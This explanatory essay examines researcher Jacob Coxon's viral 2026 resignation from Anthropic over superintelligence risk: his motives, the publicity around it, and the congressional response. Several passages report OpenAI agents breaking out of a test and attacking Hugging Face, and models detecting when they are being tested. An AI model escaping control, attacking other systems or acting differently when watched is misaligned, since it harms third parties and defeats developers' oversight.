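An employee can resign from an AI company more easily than its head can give up his interest in it. On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on the social network X that he had left Anthropic and was quitting the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. Hardly anyone outside the two companies had heard of him. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that his post had more than 115 million views by the following evening. Fewer people than that read it, because X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen. Still, no earlier resignation over AI safety had drawn nearly as many views.

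### What he said

Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the part of the thread quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he said AI developers sincerely thought the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He denied that this was a marketing stunt. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press but were more frightened in private.

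Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* includes a longer version of the thread, translated into Turkish. In it Coxon compared his two employers, saying that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it but were racing to get there first because they didn't trust anyone else to be responsible. He considered that an arrogant gamble for a private company to take.

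Coxon acknowledged that he wasn't revealing secrets, according to Gizmodo, and he has rejected the label "whistleblower". He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. He called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two in a WIRED interview reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He worried about what competition would do later, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

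These interviews are hard to reconcile with the flat statement that neither company is acting responsibly. Coxon's position makes sense if he thinks joining the race is irresponsible however careful a company is. But someone who read only the first post could easily have concluded that he had seen Anthropic break its own safety rules.

A columnist in Fortune (2026) complained that the post was vague, offered no proof and gave regulators nothing specific to act on. The columnist was right about the proof but less fair about the lack of specific actions. Coxon had suggested that American laboratories agree to slow down together, and had said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He did not say who would enforce such a ban or when it would end.

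### What he gave up

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, too early to keep any of his shares, which start to vest after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. This is a good answer to the accusation that talk of extinction is advertising, at least as far as Anthropic's shares are concerned. Mills points out that other researchers had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested.

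Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, so a Wall Street Journal reporter was wrong to tell PBS viewers that he "no longer has skin in the game" (Twin Cities PBS transcript). It isn't obvious how those shares would influence him, because they might rise if warnings of superintelligence excited investors and fall if the warnings led to a ban. Axios didn't report how much the Anthropic shares would have been worth, so outsiders can't say how large the sacrifice was.

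A resignation can also bring rewards other than money. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel notes that Coxon told *Time* he hoped to do public work like that of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Fame helps with that kind of career. But Coxon could hardly have counted on fame, since a similar resignation from Anthropic in February had drawn only about a million views, and he has said the response to his own surprised him.

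The lost shares are therefore decent evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote. His honesty is most of what matters when he reports what colleagues said in private about extinction, because he witnessed it first-hand. His word deserves less weight on whether AI will kill everyone. Giving up shares didn't make him a better forecaster, and he trained models but did not specialise in alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

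Goertzel also objects that Coxon was afraid of AI long before he worked on it. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. (Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with the money and time available, and many of them worry about AI.) The following year he reportedly received a scholarship of $20,159 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the main donors to Open Philanthropy. Goertzel admits he can't confirm the sum because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

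*The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Coxon had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. Like Amodei's discussions in 2013, this suggests an old fear, which is less likely to be a pose, and Goertzel himself thinks Coxon's fear is heartfelt. But Coxon's early reading also weakens the popular story that an ordinary engineer saw something inside the laboratories that terrified him. If he arrived expecting danger, his conclusion owes less to inside knowledge than many of his readers assumed.

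The profile doesn't suggest that he had made up his mind from the start, either. A friend once tried to talk him out of working on pretraining, arguing that it was dangerous, but he stayed. He said he had assumed governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. By 2026 he was working with models that could tell when researchers were testing them, which he described to Axios as "just a daily fact" of the job.

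### Colleagues, rivals and presidents

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after the thread appeared. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

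Hubinger's reply may be better evidence than the resignation. He has the technical credibility on alignment that Coxon lacked, he still worked at Anthropic, and he was admitting a failure in his own department while the company prepared to sell shares to the public. His 10 per cent figure is weaker evidence. Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that it was a personal estimate, and Hubinger gave no calculation for it in the reply.

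Other endorsements of Coxon's account added less than they seemed to. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names two more Anthropic safety researchers who backed it, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton. But according to the Journal's profile, Benton had left Anthropic in late August for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. He had also been on the same British team as Coxon at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Benton knew Anthropic well enough to judge the claim, but his support was not independent, because he and Coxon were old teammates who moved in the same circles.

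Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which most AI models run, said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed. Huang would lose sales if AI companies slowed down, so his reassurance should be discounted for a vested interest, just as Amodei's alarm should be.

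### Eighteen minutes

On the podcast *All-In*, David Sacks made the best-known objection to the resignation. He had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering a year earlier, when he was Trump's adviser on AI. Protos' *Trump crypto czar David Sacks exits role after 130 days* reports that he left that post to co-chair the president's council on science and technology, which also includes Huang. The conservative commentator Alexander Muse, who writes as amuse, gives the fullest version of Sacks's case.

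The case begins with the timing. The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive on the resignation at 7:46 p.m. Eastern time and Coxon posted his thread at 8:04, so somebody must have briefed the newspaper in advance. Within 15 minutes, three people who work for AI advocacy or research groups had shared the thread with their own comments: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which had helped organise the July letter; Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network; and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Muse takes these timings from the investigator Parker Thayer. Coxon's account was new or nearly new, and Muse doubts that three professionals just happened to be watching it.

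According to Muse, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker associated with Jaan Tallinn, recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Muse lists a third grant, of $1.635 million, to the AI Policy Institute, but Wildeford posted from the AI Policy Network, and Muse doesn't explain how the two organizations are connected. Muse concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's posts.

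The Journal's profile says that Coxon decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice, and that they quickly amplified what he wrote. Muse reports that Coxon told the broadcaster Bret Baier that he had worked with no one. Both accounts can be true only if Coxon meant his decision, not the announcement. He would have been harder to attack if he had told his readers at the start whom he had consulted.

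Giving a newspaper a story in advance is ordinary practice, and it suggests a plan to get attention rather than to deceive. Sacks went further and suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already intending to leave in this way. Muse agrees with Sacks about nearly everything else but declines to endorse this suggestion, because the fellowship and the scholarship "fit either story". He says Coxon's communications with the Journal would help settle the matter. Sacks had meant to ask Coxon about it on *All-In*, but Coxon cancelled his appearance.

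*INVESTIGATION*, published at the end of October in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, widened the charge. It described the July letter, the independent reports on the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation as parts of one premeditated campaign by effective altruists. Its evidence includes who had an account on the movement's web forum, who had shared a house and who had dated whom. This shows that many people who worry about AI know one another and draw on the same few donors, but not that they planned the events. Nobody has suggested that effective altruists got OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

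The network also can't explain why this post got so many more views than earlier ones. Campaigners with the same views were around in May 2024, when Jan Leike left OpenAI with a very similar complaint, and in February 2026, when Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic warning that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg gives Leike's post 6.1 million views and Sharma's roughly 1 million in two days. An exclusive in a national newspaper surely helped Coxon, but three early comments from campaigners don't account for a hundredfold difference.

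Organised publicity changes what a listener should conclude from the attention a warning gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 researchers leave AI companies in a year, two of them because they fear extinction. If campaigners make those two famous and nobody hears from the other 198, the public will think that fear is a common reason for leaving. The two may be sincere, and publicity makes their arguments neither better nor worse. But a listener who wants to know how many insiders are afraid should look at surveys or at the share of employees who signed the July letter.

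The help also gave opponents an easy reply, that "funded groups spread this within minutes." Earlier experiments showed that alleging a conflict of interest can turn people against a scientist's claim even when nobody has found a fault in the work, and this reply works in the same way. Nobody seems to have measured whether it reduced Coxon's credibility with the public.

### Why this warning spread

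The researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in his AI newsletter, *Interconnects*, that Coxon had "stumbled into" a powder keg without knowing what would follow. Lambert's account is the opposite of Sacks's, and the sequence of events gives Lambert's some support (Interconnects).

The most important of those events was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. When Leike resigned, an AI system escaping its developers' control was a hypothetical danger. By the time Coxon resigned, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company. Coxon cited the attack in his thread as a warning shot. AI company employees had also published their letter on pacing by then.

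Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. When Hinton left Google in 2023, few Americans had an opinion about them. In the spring of 2026, polls began to show majorities against them. By September, 64 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved that summer to pause or restrict construction. Someone angry about an electricity bill may be more willing to believe the worst of the companies responsible, even if they don't fear extinction.

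Luck may also have played a part. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it themselves. A small early advantage can start a cascade, which can spread true and false claims equally easily, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more right than Leike or Sharma.

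### Congress before and after

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had tried to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of the resignation. Twenty-seven members of Congress reposted the thread. Much of what lawmakers did next, however, had started without Coxon.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face disclose the break-in |
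| 23 July | Ted Lieu introduces the AI Kill Switch Act in the House, and Jay Obernolte introduces an amended FRONTIER Act |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish their letter on pacing |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Sanders cites Coxon in support of the bill |
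| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay on pacing |

In his press release, Lieu gave the Hugging Face break-in as his reason for acting, which is better evidence of a cause than the dates alone. The Stanford Review points out that Anthropic was the largest contributor to Obernolte's campaign and the second largest to Lieu's. If Anthropic hoped to buy the law it wanted, Obernolte was a poor choice, because the draft the company circulated in October was, in its critics' view, much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

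thezvi reports that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, persuaded Casar that AI threatened human survival. Casar had announced his bill before anyone outside Coxon's circle knew about the resignation, so Coxon gave him and Sanders a witness for a proposal they had already made.

Lichtenberg may have confused the order of events in Britain when he counted a Labour MP's proposal to ban out-of-control AI development among the responses to Coxon. If he means Alex Sobel's bill, it came before Coxon's post. Sobel introduced it on 8 September, and Coxon posted after one in the morning on 9 September, London time.

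One report, The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), credits the resignation with a new bill. It says Cruz joined Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune to sponsor a law that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that created a catastrophic risk. That would be a remarkable turn for Cruz, but the claim needs better confirmation. The article gives neither a title nor a number for the bill, and Lichtenberg, who covered Cruz's reaction two days earlier, mentions no such plan.

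The clearest change was that lawmakers were more eager to talk. Soares used to struggle to get their attention. After the resignation he went to Washington to meet one representative, and others kept joining. He told *New York* magazine's Intelligencer that about six members had come through "frantically asking a bunch of questions", such as how much time was left. This is Soares's own account, and it favors him, but with that many members involved, others could easily contradict it if it were false.

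A Senate subcommittee also held a hearing on rogue AI agents. The witnesses included Kokotajlo, who had been among the first to share Coxon's thread, and the president of METR, which had investigated the break-in. An observer quoted by thezvi, who was delighted by the event, reported that the senators already knew the Hugging Face case in detail and that all of them wanted new legislation and stricter liability for developers. One asked whether Congress should make it illegal for AI systems to build their own successors. By this account, the senators worried about losing control of AI systems and about loss of life, but not necessarily about human extinction, and their questions had more to do with the incident than with Coxon's post.

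California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the break-in, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating hacking incidents and loss of control at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither inquiry depended on anything Coxon had said, since he had disclosed no misconduct.

The Democratic pollster David Shor found that AI gained as much importance for voters in a single week that autumn as in the whole previous year, which included the Hugging Face attack. If that was the week of the resignation, something in it moved voters more than the attack had. But Amodei's essay and the other company heads' replies came only four days after Coxon's thread, and millions of people would have heard about all of them together. thezvi welcomed the shift but doubted that it was as large as the polling suggested.

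In the same poll, 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, yet they ranked AI 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime. Those figures give a member of Congress more reason to speak about AI than to spend a year on a bill. At the end of November, Amodei and his critics were still arguing about what a federal law should contain.
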